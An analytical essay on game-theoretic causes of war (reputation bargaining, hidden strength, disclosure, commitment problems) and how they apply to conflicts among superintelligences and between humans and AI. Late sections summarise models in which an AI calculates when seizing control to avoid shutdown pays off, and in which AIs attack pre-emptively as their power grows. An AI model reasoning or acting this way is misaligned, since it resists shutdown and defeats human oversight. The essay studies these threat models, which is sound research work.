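Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, show how a small doubt about whether a rival is stubborn can turn bargaining into a war of attrition. They start with a version of Rubinstein's model in which two rational players agree at once, then give each player some chance of being stubborn. A stubborn player always demands the same share and never accepts less.

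Suppose a stubborn player always demands 60 of the 100 units. A rational player can demand 60 too, hoping its rival will think it is stubborn. If both do this, one of them has to back down and accept 40. Levin (2006), in lecture notes on this model, explains that a player who reveals it is rational has basically admitted defeat, because its rival can keep acting stubborn until that player gives in.

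How long the players hold out depends on how impatient they are. If a player discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, it loses 40*r* a year by putting off a payoff of 40. If its rival gives in at a rate *h*, it gains an average of 20*h* a year by waiting, because it gets 60 instead of 40 when the rival gives in. Waiting and giving in are equally good when *h* is 2*r*. With a discount rate of 5%, each side gives in at a rate of 10% a year, and the dispute lasts about five years on average.

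Only rational players give in, so the longer the dispute lasts, the more likely it is that the other side is stubborn. If each side had a 1% chance of being stubborn at the start, the dispute ends within about 46 years unless both are stubborn, in which case it never ends. The chance of that is one in 10,000.

A rational player expects to get just 40 units, because it could have had 40 by giving in at once. So the two sides together lose at least 20 of the 100 units through delay. Looking stubborn helps a player when only one side can do it convincingly. If A has a 10% chance of being stubborn and B has a 1% chance, B gives in immediately nine times out of ten.

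Abreu and Gul found that once offers are frequent, making them more often doesn't remove the delay. The waste does disappear if stubborn players are extremely rare and make many different demands. Rational players can then choose which stubborn type to imitate, and a modest demand puts a player in a stronger position because its rival gains more by accepting. But if 60 is the only stubborn demand, the sides still lose at least 20 units even when each has only a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn.

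People seem to behave roughly as this model predicts. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015, *Bargaining and reputation*) ran laboratory experiments with stubborn types and found that the human subjects imitated them.

### Does one side have to be wrong?

The screening example shows that two agents can go to war without either being wrong about how it would go. The optimists in the 2017 LessWrong debate denied this, arguing that war happens only because the agents disagree about how it would go, so at least one of them must be wrong.

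Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is weak, and 40% of agents like B are in fact weak. A puts its own chance of winning a war at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56%. A strong B knows that A's chance is only 40%. Their estimates differ, but each is correct given what that agent knows. A demands 90 units, and this leads to war 60% of the time. Even when it does, the demand was reasonable given what A knew.

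Their disagreement about the odds isn't what prevents a settlement. A estimates that war is worth 46 units to it, and a strong B would let it have up to 50, so both would prefer a settlement that gives A 48 units to a war. A risks war anyway because it has a good chance of getting 90. When only B's costs are secret, the two sides agree about the odds but may still fight.

If wars start this way, chance determines which disputes become wars. *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed on heads.

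Some wars involve disagreements about strength. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about its opponent and knew how far its own army had improved. It couldn't easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe what it said about its forces, and revealing its plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

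The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational agents can't disagree like this about the chance of an event if they started with the same prior probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them.

To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that A puts its chance of winning at 70% and that B puts A's chance at 40%. In every situation consistent with this common knowledge, A's private evidence leads it to an estimate of 70%, so A's average chance of winning across those situations must be 70%. By the same reasoning about B's evidence, the average must be 40%. But both agents average over the same situations with the same prior probabilities, so they can't get different answers.

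For example, say A and B both think there is a 50% chance that A's new weapon works. Each secretly runs an independent test that is right 80% of the time. A's test is positive, so A's estimate rises to 80%, while B's test is negative, so B's estimate falls to 20%. If they exchange these numbers honestly, each can work out the other's result, and both return to 50%. However, Aumann's theorem doesn't give them a reason to be honest, and A would like B to think the weapon works whatever A's test showed.

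In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) use similar reasoning to challenge the popular idea that wars start because both sides are optimistic. They show that mutual optimism can't cause a war between rational sides if everyone knows that war is wasteful, war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement, and both can see that it is about to begin. If B is willing to fight, it has probably seen evidence in its favour, so A should become less confident, and vice versa.

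In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) object that Fey and Ramsay's models let one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They argue that optimism can lead to war through the risk-return trade-off, because a more optimistic side makes bigger demands. In the screening example, A raises its demand from 50 to 90 as it becomes more confident that B is weak.

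Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, extended their analysis to models in which either side can start a war. They found that wars can happen without mutual optimism and that mutual optimism doesn't always lead to war. The two camps disagree about whether optimism explains war, but a rational side can end up at war in both camps' models, which refutes the claim that someone has to be wrong for a war to happen.

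### What would greater intelligence change?

Greater intelligence would remove some disagreements about strength. Two sides with the same facts about their weapons and tactics can reach different conclusions because war is so complicated. Fearon attributes such disagreements to bounded rationality, meaning limits on the ability to reason. Two superintelligences with the same facts and the same prior probabilities would reach the same conclusion.

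Superintelligent agents might also keep fewer secrets. A superintelligence could work out a lot about a rival from its factories, power use and past behaviour, and could learn more from the details of a single battle than from who won it. But its rival would also be better at deception, and a data centre looks much the same from outside however capable the program running in it is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists private information among the main causes of conflict between AI agents, but also suggests taking advantage of how unusually transparent such agents could be.

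The other effects don't depend on poor reasoning. A demands 90 from an unknown B because it calculated the odds correctly, while a timid agent that always asked for 50 would never have to fight. An agent that uses Bayes' rule perfectly still needs the 37 battles if it sees only who won. In a war of attrition, the waste depends on the value of the prize, and in Abreu and Gul's model, the delay depends on the players' impatience and what a stubborn player demands.

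Learning slightly more about a rival can even make war more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B is weak. This is less than one third, so A plays it safe and demands 50. Then A hires spies to find out which type B is. If they report that B is weak, A demands 90, as long as they are right more than about 54% of the time. There is a war whenever B is strong and the spies say that it is weak:

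| How often the spies are right | Chance of war | A's average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, no better than guessing | 0% | 50 |
| 60% | 28% | 51.6 |
| 90% | 7% | 59.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 62 |

*Rational Quagmires*, by Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman, also finds that reducing uncertainty may make war more likely. In its model, rebels grow weaker as they fight, and the government may keep fighting after early failures because it becomes more confident that the rebels are about to collapse. In the spying example, A would gain from hiring even the spies who are right only 60% of the time, although hiring them raises the chance of war from zero to 28%.

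## Could rivals reveal their strength safely?

If A knew for certain how strong B was, it would only make demands that B would accept. Optimists therefore argue that B should solve the problem of private information by proving its strength before the bargaining starts. A weak B would rather not reveal its strength, but A may be able to learn just as much from its silence.

### Why does silence look like weakness?

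Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 units and a war would use up 10 units on each side. B is equally likely to be weak, medium or strong, with a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of winning. They settle by giving B a share of the prize equal to A's estimate of B's chance of winning. B can let A's inspectors in or turn them away, but it can't fake what they find.

1. If every type of B turned the inspectors away, A would put B's chance at the average, 40%, and offer 40 units. A strong B can get 60 by proving its strength, so it lets them in.
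2. A B that refuses must now be weak or medium, so A offers it 30. A medium B can get 40 by proving its strength, so it lets them in too.
3. Only a weak B still refuses. A therefore offers 20 units, the same as if the inspectors had looked.

Economists call this unraveling. A ends up knowing B's strength in every case, and each type gets 10 units more than it would by fighting.

The idea comes from work on salespeople. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can be vague. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls this attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning that the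 buyer assumes any information the seller withholds is very unfavourable. The seller's best response is to disclose everything.

### What does the argument need?

Unraveling works under these conditions:

- B can prove its strength and can't fake the proof.
- Proving it costs B less than it gains.
- A knows that B is able to prove it.
- A strong B does better if A knows that it is strong.
- Everyone agrees which type is the worst one to be taken for.
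- The proof doesn't give away anything else that A could use.

According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), disclosure costs prevent unraveling only if they are large enough to cancel somebody's benefit from disclosing. A strong B gains 10 units by settling instead of fighting, so it will accept a loss of up to 10 to prove its strength. If it can prove this convincingly only by firing expensive missiles, it may prefer to keep them for the war.

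Doubt about whether B has any proof is more damaging. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this point to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, in which silence could mean that the sender has nothing to report. Suppose half of the agents of each type cannot prove their strength. A B that stays silent then has a 35% chance of winning on average, so A offers 35 units. That is more than a weak B expects from fighting, but a strong B without proof expects 50 and turns the offer down, so one dispute in six ends in war.

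The condition that a strong B gains from revealing its strength fails if A can make a single final demand. A would then leave a strong B with exactly 50 units, the same as it could get by fighting, so B has no reason to let anyone inspect it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games in which the better-informed side doesn't benefit from full openness, and finds that this side can even end up worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

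Strength seems easy to rank, since everyone would like to look stronger. Other military secrets, such as the location of forces, can't be ranked this way. If B's forces are in the north, B wants A to think they are in the south, and vice versa, so A can't treat B's silence as bad news about B. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a proof that unraveling, in which every type ends up revealing itself because silence looks bad, is guaranteed if there are no such circles of types that want to pass for one another.

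### Revealing a secret only after the other side has agreed

The last condition on the list is probably the hardest to meet. In an example from the same paper, B has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army will find out which. Say that if A attacks the right place, A gains 15 units and B loses 15, but if A attacks the wrong one, A loses 20. Guessing would lose A 2.5 units on average, so A will attack only if it knows where the weak point is. A strong B that lets the inspectors in gets 60 − 15 = 45 units, which is less than the 50 it expects from war, so it keeps them out and fights.

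B could instead use conditional disclosure, letting inspectors in only if A has already committed to dividing the prize according to what they find and to not exploiting the weak point. Every type of B again gets 10 units more than it would by fighting, and so does A.

In the later version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, prove that this works very generally. Each agent submits a device, meaning a fixed rule that reads the other agents' devices and then determines what the agent discloses and what it does. The theorem covers every outcome that meets two requirements:

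- Some joint plan, possibly a random one, would produce it.
- It gives each type of each agent at least as much as that type could secure if the others did their worst to it while hiding their own secrets.

Any such outcome is an equilibrium, including those that waste nothing. Each agent submits a device that discloses everything and carries out the plan if the other devices match it. If another agent's device doesn't match, the device reveals nothing to that agent and punishes it. An agent that submits something else therefore gets no more than the plan would have given it. A weak B would gain by claiming a strong B's share, but it can't lie about its strength because the plan relies on verified strength.

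The gains from disclosure can be large. One of their examples is an auction in which both bidders pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins, much like an arms race. Each bidder privately values the prize at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. If neither reveals its value, a bidder who values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects a profit of 0.32. If both disclose on condition that the one with the lower value bids nothing, the other can win with a token bid. Before learning its rival's value, the same bidder then expects a profit of almost 0.64.

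The theorem assumes that disclosures can't be false, that devices are readable and binding, and that the agents have the same prior probabilities and trust a shared source of randomness. It also proves only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, so the agents would still have to find one. In the previous section's example with two types of B, suppose A is 60% sure that B is weak. Demanding 90 units and risking war is worth 66 to A on average, while dividing the prize according to each side's chance of victory is worth 64, so A would reject that division. A would accept a deal that gave it 5 units more whichever type B is, and B would still do better than by fighting.

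Devices that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are also fragile, because a trivial difference in the code would trigger the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that judges other programs by their behaviour, running each one to see whether it would disclose and cooperate. But if the other program runs the same check, the two could simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each program has a small chance of cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal makes them all do so together. A cheat can occasionally exploit this, but if the chance is 1%, cheating gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

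### How would A know that the proof is real?

This technology requires more transparency and a greater ability to commit than current AI systems or human institutions have, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. B would have to show that the code it shares is the code that controls it, a problem the pessimist raised in the 2017 LessWrong debate. A may also learn B's secrets from that code without revealing its own.

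One proposal is for each agent to put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other's code in full but can't act on the outside world. The copies report back only what the agents' devices have decided. If a copy tries to send out anything the other agent refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

This method prevents leaks better than it detects fakes. B could put in a doctored copy that sincerely believes it owns a thousand missiles, and only checking for the missiles themselves would expose it. The agents also need a box that neither has tampered with.

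Hardware for a commercial version of this already exists. An inventor who explains an idea to a buyer may find that the buyer no longer needs to pay for it. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that both sides send AI agents to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a tamper-proof part of a computer. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents reach a deal, and otherwise the buyer learns nothing. Stephenson and colleagues find that this fully protects inventions only up to a certain value, above which the inventor should disclose only part of the idea. A secret that could decide who gets a galaxy would presumably be worth far more than that, so the scheme would not fully protect it.

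Agents from different developers might not be able to read each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible implementations. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise the same problem for separately trained neural networks, and think the networks' developers may have to coordinate in advance. Agents may also have no time to make themselves transparent. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay points out that early AGIs might be able to start a war before they can build transparent successors, and that an agent that spends time on transparency could fall behind a rival that doesn't.

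Instead of revealing its code, B could show its strength in a small trial war, but a good result might be a bluff. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is strong. A strong B would always do well in the trial, while a weak B could rig a good result 30% of the time. If B does well, A should raise its estimate only to about 15%. More trials would help if a weak B had to get lucky each time, but not if the same trick kept working. A strong B also has reason to hold back its best weapons, in case A learns from the trial how to stop them.

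### What if showing a weapon makes it useless?

Some weapons work only as long as the enemy doesn't know about them. A software exploit, for example, breaks into a computer system through a flaw its owner hasn't noticed. If B demonstrates the exploit, A fixes the flaw and B loses its extra strength.

A trusted arbiter might let rivals reveal their strength safely. Both sides would describe all their weapons to the arbiter in confidence, and the arbiter would simulate the war and announce the odds. The sides could then settle the conflict by a lottery with those odds. But the odds can reveal that one side has a hidden advantage. If A expected to win easily and the arbiter announces even odds, A knows that B has something hidden, and can refuse the lottery and go looking for it.

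A critic of the idea posted a small game online that shows how serious this problem is. Alice is stronger than Bob, but there is a 50% chance that Bob has an exploit, and only he knows whether he does. Bob can surrender, propose binding arbitration or attack immediately. If he surrenders or proposes arbitration, Alice can accept, refuse and fight, or first run an audit that lowers her payoff by 3 and removes any exploit.

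A war transfers 20 units of resources from the loser to the winner and destroys 2 of the winner's units and 10 of the loser's, so the winner gains 18 and the loser loses 30. Alice always wins unless Bob has an exploit and she hasn't done an audit. In that case each side has an even chance of winning, and each loses 6 on average. Surrender transfers 20 to Alice without damage. Arbitration does the same if Bob has no exploit. If he has one, a coin flip decides which side gives the other 20.

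If Bob always proposes arbitration, Alice's average results are:

| | Accept arbitration | Fight without an audit | Audit, then fight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob has an exploit | 0 | −6 | 15 |
| Bob has no exploit | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Average | 10 | 6 | 15 |

Alice should refuse, do the audit and fight, because 15 is more than 10. So it can't be an equilibrium for Bob always to propose arbitration and Alice always to accept.

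The critic found 17 equilibria, all of which involve some war. Fourteen of them depend on Alice making an empty threat to reject a surrender, which would give her 20, when she can't get more than 18 by fighting. In the other three, Bob surrenders if he has no exploit and attacks immediately if he has one, before Alice can do an audit. He doesn't propose arbitration because Alice would take it as a sign that he had an exploit. Half of these disputes end in war, and on average Alice gains 7 and Bob loses 13.

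The arbiter can't fix this by changing the awards. Bob won't accept an average loss of more than 6 if he has an exploit, because he would lose only 6 by attacking, or more than 20 if he doesn't, because he would lose only 20 by surrendering. Alice would therefore average at most 13 from arbitration, still less than 15.

### Would it help to sign the treaty first?

Supporters of arbitration reply that the arbiter would require both rivals to sign a binding treaty covering every possible result before either revealed anything. If the simulation then showed that Bob would win with a secret weapon, Alice would learn about the weapon, but she would already be bound to give Bob what the treaty specified. She would lose what she would have lost in a real war, except for the damage caused by the fighting.

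Alice and Bob would both benefit from such a treaty. With universal arbitration, Alice gains 10 on average and Bob loses 10, so each does 3 better than when Bob attacks or surrenders.

However, agreements in the game are already binding once both sides accept them. Arbitration fails because Alice can hear Bob's proposal, refuse it and still have time for an audit. The reply therefore assumes that she has to sign before she can audit, or that an audit isn't worthwhile. With the other numbers unchanged, she would accept arbitration if the audit cost more than 8, or if she thought the chance of an exploit was below 25%. Two superintelligences that met as strangers might each start an audit as soon as it noticed the other.

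The reply also assumes that the arbiter simulates the war the two sides would actually fight. Alice could reasonably insist on a simulation in which she has done her audit, since she would do one before fighting. But the audit would make Bob's exploit useless, so he would do better to attack while it still worked. Both sides also have to trust the arbiter's honesty and its ability to predict a war between agents that may be cleverer than it is. Someone must then make the loser comply with the result.

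### Can better information make things worse?

In the spying example, slightly better information made war more likely, but A, the side that got the information, still gained from it. Recent work gives examples in which information hurts the side it is supposed to help. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, had to use games that aren't zero-sum for this. In one of them, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and none. The defender's payoff comes first:

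| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| None | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker that doesn't know which type of defender it faces expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. So it launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

Now suppose the defender has a loyal AI that knows the defender's type and can prove it to the attacker. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it and the attacker stays away. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack on a weak defender. Unraveling works perfectly here, but it lowers the defender's average payoff from 2, when nobody can prove anything, to −3.5. The AI can avoid this by keeping quiet only if it can bind itself to silence before it learns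 the defender's type.

Even information that stays private can hurt the player who receives it. In another of their games, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states is the true one, or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so a defender without information declines, and the attacker's best response gives the defender a payoff of 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the true state, the defender guesses correctly. The attacker expects this and switches to a different move, which reduces the defender's payoff to 2.

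Truthful disclosure can also manipulate. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, consider a cautious player who always picks the option with the best worst case. Going left gives this player 0 or 2, and going right gives 1 or 3, depending on what the opponent does next. The player goes right and gets 3. But if the opponent first commits to the move that makes left worth 2, the player goes left, which now has the better worst case, and gets 2. The opponent raises its own payoff from 2 to 3 without lying. This works only on a player who ignores the opponent's motives. A player who knew the opponent's payoffs and expected a rational reply would have seen that going right leads to 3.

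The example of the strong and weak defenders doesn't depend on anyone's caution or stupidity, but it leaves out bargaining. If the two sides could transfer payoffs, a weak defender could give the attacker 2 units in exchange for launching only a minor attack. The attacker would end up with 4 instead of 3, and the defender with 0 instead of −10. This works only if the attacker, knowing that the defender is weak, doesn't take the 2 units and launch the major attack anyway.

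## What if neither side can bind itself to a settlement?

Two agents that know everything about each other can still go to war if one of them would break any settlement they made. This is a commitment problem, and Powell thinks it explains long wars better than hidden information does. Powell draws on Fearon's research to note that the two sides in a civil war usually understand each other's strength and tactics after a few years. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten.

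### A rival that is growing stronger

Suppose A and B dispute a reserve that yields 100 units of energy in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything the reserve yields from then on, and each side uses up 10 units. A would win with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second, because B is growing quickly. Both agents know this, and neither minds waiting.

1. If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units, and B expects 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30.
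2. If A waits, B can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units from a war in the second period. B won't settle for less than that, so A can get at most 40.
3. Even if B lets A have the whole yield of the first period, peace gives A at most 100 + 40 = 140 units.

A therefore attacks, although the war wastes 20 units and both would prefer a deal that gave A 160 units and B 40. Under that deal, B would have to accept 40 units in the second period, even though it could then get 60 by fighting. B would promise this, but A knows that B would have no reason to keep the promise.

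This is a preventive war, in which a declining side attacks before its rival gets too strong. Powell gives a general condition for it. Let *M* be what a side can secure by fighting, *V* the total value of the prize from now on, and *d* the discount factor. If B is the rising side, there is no peaceful way out when

*d* × *M*(B, next period) − *M*(B, now) > *V* − [*M*(A, now) + *M*(B, now)].

The left side is the growth in B's power, and the right side is what the two agents save by not fighting. In the example, B's power grows by 60 − 30 = 30 units, while not fighting saves only 200 − (150 + 30) = 20 units.

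The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the same 200 units arrive in four instalments of 50, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in three equal steps. After the first step, B could expect 45 units from fighting, only 15 more than before. A can therefore get up to 155 units from peace, so it has no need to attack. The later steps don't cause a war either.

Powell also considers a prize that provides benefits forever. If war would destroy a fraction *f* of it and the agents are very patient, the declining side attacks when its chance of winning is about to drop suddenly by more than *f*/(1 − *f*). This threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, but just over one point if war would destroy 1%. Two superintelligences disputing a galaxy that their war would barely damage might therefore fight because the odds are about to shift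 slightly.

Such a war could start quickly and still last a long time. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that existing theories of commitment problems don't explain how the fighting ends. If one side wins a few battles but leaves the other able to recover, the winner faces the same commitment problem as before, so it may have to keep fighting until the other side can never threaten it again.

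### The advantage of striking first

A side may also attack because it fears that its rival will attack first, which is called pre-emptive war. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, because a cheat can expect punishment next time, but a gunslinger who kills his rival doesn't have to fear punishment from him.

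Suppose A and B dispute 100 units, and war would again use up 10 units on each side. A would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. A can expect 60 units from striking first, and B can expect 45 from doing the same. Persuading both to hold back would take 105 units, but there are only 100.

Under Fearon's condition, no settlement is self-enforcing if the difference between A's two chances of winning is greater than the combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. Here the difference is 0.25 and the combined costs are 0.2, so no settlement would hold. If the chances were 0.65 and 0.5 instead, any division that gave A between 55 and 60 units would hold. In A. Nobody's scenario of a silent war between AGIs, whoever strikes first is certain to win, so no division holds unless war would destroy at least as much as the prize is worth.

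This problem arises only when attacking first improves a side's chance of winning. A weapon that only reduces the resources an attack uses up narrows the range of workable deals, and one that makes wars more decisive can deter both sides from fighting. Fearon doubts that many real wars have started because attacking was the best choice whatever the other side did. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often raises the chance of war by narrowing the range of workable deals.

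Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power, because a side that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Second-strike forces help by reducing the advantage of striking first.

### Concessions and the cost of staying on guard

Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. For instance, whoever held the Golan Heights in the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours had a military advantage. It seems natural for a state to refuse to give up anything like this, because each concession would weaken it and lead to further demands.

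Powell describes Fearon's surprising 1996 result that the two sides never fight if each small concession only slightly changes their odds of winning a war. One side keeps demanding a little more, and the other keeps giving way because each new demand leaves it no worse off than a war would. But they may fight if a small concession can make the odds of winning jump, for example because it includes a mountain pass. If war destroys a fraction *f* of the prize, Powell finds that the jump must be at least *f*/(1 − *f*) to guarantee a war, the same threshold as for preventive war.

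A state may also attack because deterring its rival takes too much of its resources. Suppose A and B each get 50 units per period but have to use 15 of them on weapons to deter the other, which leaves each with 35. A war would destroy a tenth of the combined 100 units per period and give the remaining 90 to the winner, who would no longer have anyone to deter. If the two sides are equally likely to win, each can expect 45 units per period from war, which is more than it gets from armed peace. Both would do better still by disarming and keeping all 50, but either side could gain by cheating.

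President Eisenhower considered this problem in 1953, while the United States was still well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. He worried that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

### Fighting on to avoid worse terms

In the model in *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003), two states can fight even though both have complete information and the balance of power never changes. They take turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's model of bargaining, and after each rejection they both choose whether to attack. Slantchev set the model up to favour peace, in that fighting brings only losses, both sides like peace best, and staying peaceful between offers is an equilibrium.

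Suppose each side gets 50 units per round in peace and nothing while they fight, and a unit one round later is worth 0.99 units now. This could be an equilibrium:

- For ten rounds, both sides make offers that they know the other will reject, and they fight after each one. Then they agree to 50 units each.
- If either side stops fighting or makes a serious offer early, both switch to another equilibrium that gives this side the worst terms its rival can make it accept, say 30 units per round.

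Fighting for ten rounds is worth as much to A as getting 45 units every round from the start, while stopping early is worth only about 30. So A keeps fighting, and B does the same. With these numbers, the fighting could last almost 50 rounds. The threat of worse terms is credible because a side that refused them would face more attacks, and its rival would lose its advantage if it didn't attack.

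Faster negotiation doesn't remove the delay. Each round is shorter and does less damage, so the sides can fight for more rounds before stopping becomes worthwhile.

The terms each side can get depend on how much it can hurt the other, as well as on how much it can endure. Slantchev's example is Japan in 1945. Japanese commanders no longer expected to win, but they had over two million men under arms and hoped that heavy American losses in an invasion would get them better terms. Slantchev argues that they gave up when the Soviet Union attacked and Japan's army in Manchuria collapsed, because they saw they could no longer do enough damage. The model can't explain this change of mind, since everyone in it has complete information from the start.

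Powell considers explanations like this weak unless someone can say why the sides would end up in a wasteful equilibrium when they could both do better in another. But Slantchev's result shows that complete information and rationality are not enough to guarantee peace.

### Humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the theory of commitment problems to a conflict between humanity and AIs with roughly human-level power. He expects AIs' chance of winning to rise over time because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may start to improve themselves. Humans might therefore attack while they still could, or AIs might expect this and attack first.

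Of these, sudden new abilities and self-improvement seem the most dangerous, because gradual change leaves more room for a deal. In a conflict between two superintelligences, the danger from self-improvement depends on whether one improves faster than the other. If both double their power every month, neither falls behind, so neither has a reason to attack early to avoid being overtaken.

Goldstein also points out that humans and AIs would have to bargain over things that are sources of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and one that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger. To solve this, he proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities can grow. This would work in the two-period example if B could prove that it was limiting its own growth. As long as A's chance of winning stayed at 0.4 or higher, A could get at least 150 units from peace and would have nothing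 to gain by attacking.

Goldstein thinks a war would be hard to contain once it started. Human enemies often recognise the same limits on the fighting, such as a coastline or the taboo on nuclear weapons, without explicitly agreeing on them. An AI might have no cities or civilians of its own, which would give it less reason to spare anyone else's.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that gets 1 unit of reward per step for as long as it runs. At each step, humans might shut it down. The AI can end this risk by seizing control, which always succeeds but reduces its total reward by *C* units. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the discount factor is 0.99, cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AI and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*. It will therefore seize control if *C* is less than about 49. Humans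 who understand this will want to shut it down first, so peace isn't stable.

A less patient AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would accept a loss of at most 3.7 units to overpower humans, even if the chance of shutdown was 10% per step. An AI that strongly disliked overpowering humans wouldn't do it at all.

These results depend heavily on assuming that a takeover can't fail. If failure meant immediate shutdown, even a free attempt would need about a 51% chance of success to be worth making. The model also leaves out bargaining. If humans could bind themselves never to shut the AI down, cooperating would be worth 100 units to it, more than a free takeover. But humans would be unwise to give up their only protection against an AI they don't trust, and the AI would have no reason to believe the promise without some way to enforce it.

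### Could the agents merge?

Optimists reply that superintelligences wouldn't have to rely on promises. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs that want to cooperate to two corporations. If the corporations trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because they keep secrets from each other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company acts in its owners' interests.

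AIs might be able to avoid both problems by merging, as proposed in the 2017 LessWrong debate. They would build a new AI together and let it take over everything they own. In Dai's version, the new AI would pursue a weighted average of their goals. Each side would only have to check that it was built with the agreed goals. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, because both sides can watch the new one being built.

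In the two-period example, A and B could build a successor straight away and give it the reserve and both armies. It would use 160 units for A's goals and 40 for B's. B couldn't demand more in the second period because it would no longer have an army.

Giving the successor a weighted average of the two goals might not produce this division, though. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants thumbtacks, and each item takes one unit of energy to make. If the successor values a paperclip at 0.8 and a thumbtack at 0.2, it will make only paperclips. A and B could instead write the 160–40 division into its goals, or choose one of their goals for it by a lottery that A has an 80% chance of winning.

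Dai suggests that any society of AIs might eventually merge into one. AIs could also rewrite themselves to share a combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that none of them cheated. But Dai asks who could act as the third party when only two groups are left.

Dai returned to the idea in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans could live safely alongside far more capable robots if the robots used the same laws among themselves as they did with humans. Dai replies that AIs able to merge won't need laws to keep peace with each other, so they wouldn't have that reason to preserve laws that protect humans. An AI that lets humans shut it down might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a disadvantage.

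### Commitments that depend on each other

Agents may not need to merge if they can make promises that depend on each other's promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who can each be cooperative or aggressive. Each does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated.

Now suppose each side can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer. If one side hires a flexible lawyer, the other should do the same, because any other choice would make the first side's lawyer aggressive. Both sides therefore cooperate without having to trust each other.

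When each side's promise depends on what the other side does, the two promises can be impossible to keep together. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement would have to specify a price for every advertisement the other shop might run.

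Clifton and colleagues rely on a theorem that conditional commitments make any efficient settlement possible if it gives each side more than it could guarantee itself alone. The theorem holds even though each player can refuse to commit and play the original game instead. In one of their examples, a player who fights gets 10 if the other gives in, and the one who gives in gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give in, they get nothing. The best fair result is to choose at random who gives in, which is worth 5 to each on average.

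The two sides can do this without a trusted coin by each secretly picking heads or tails and then revealing their choices. One side wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they don't. As long as either side picks at random, the other can't influence the odds.

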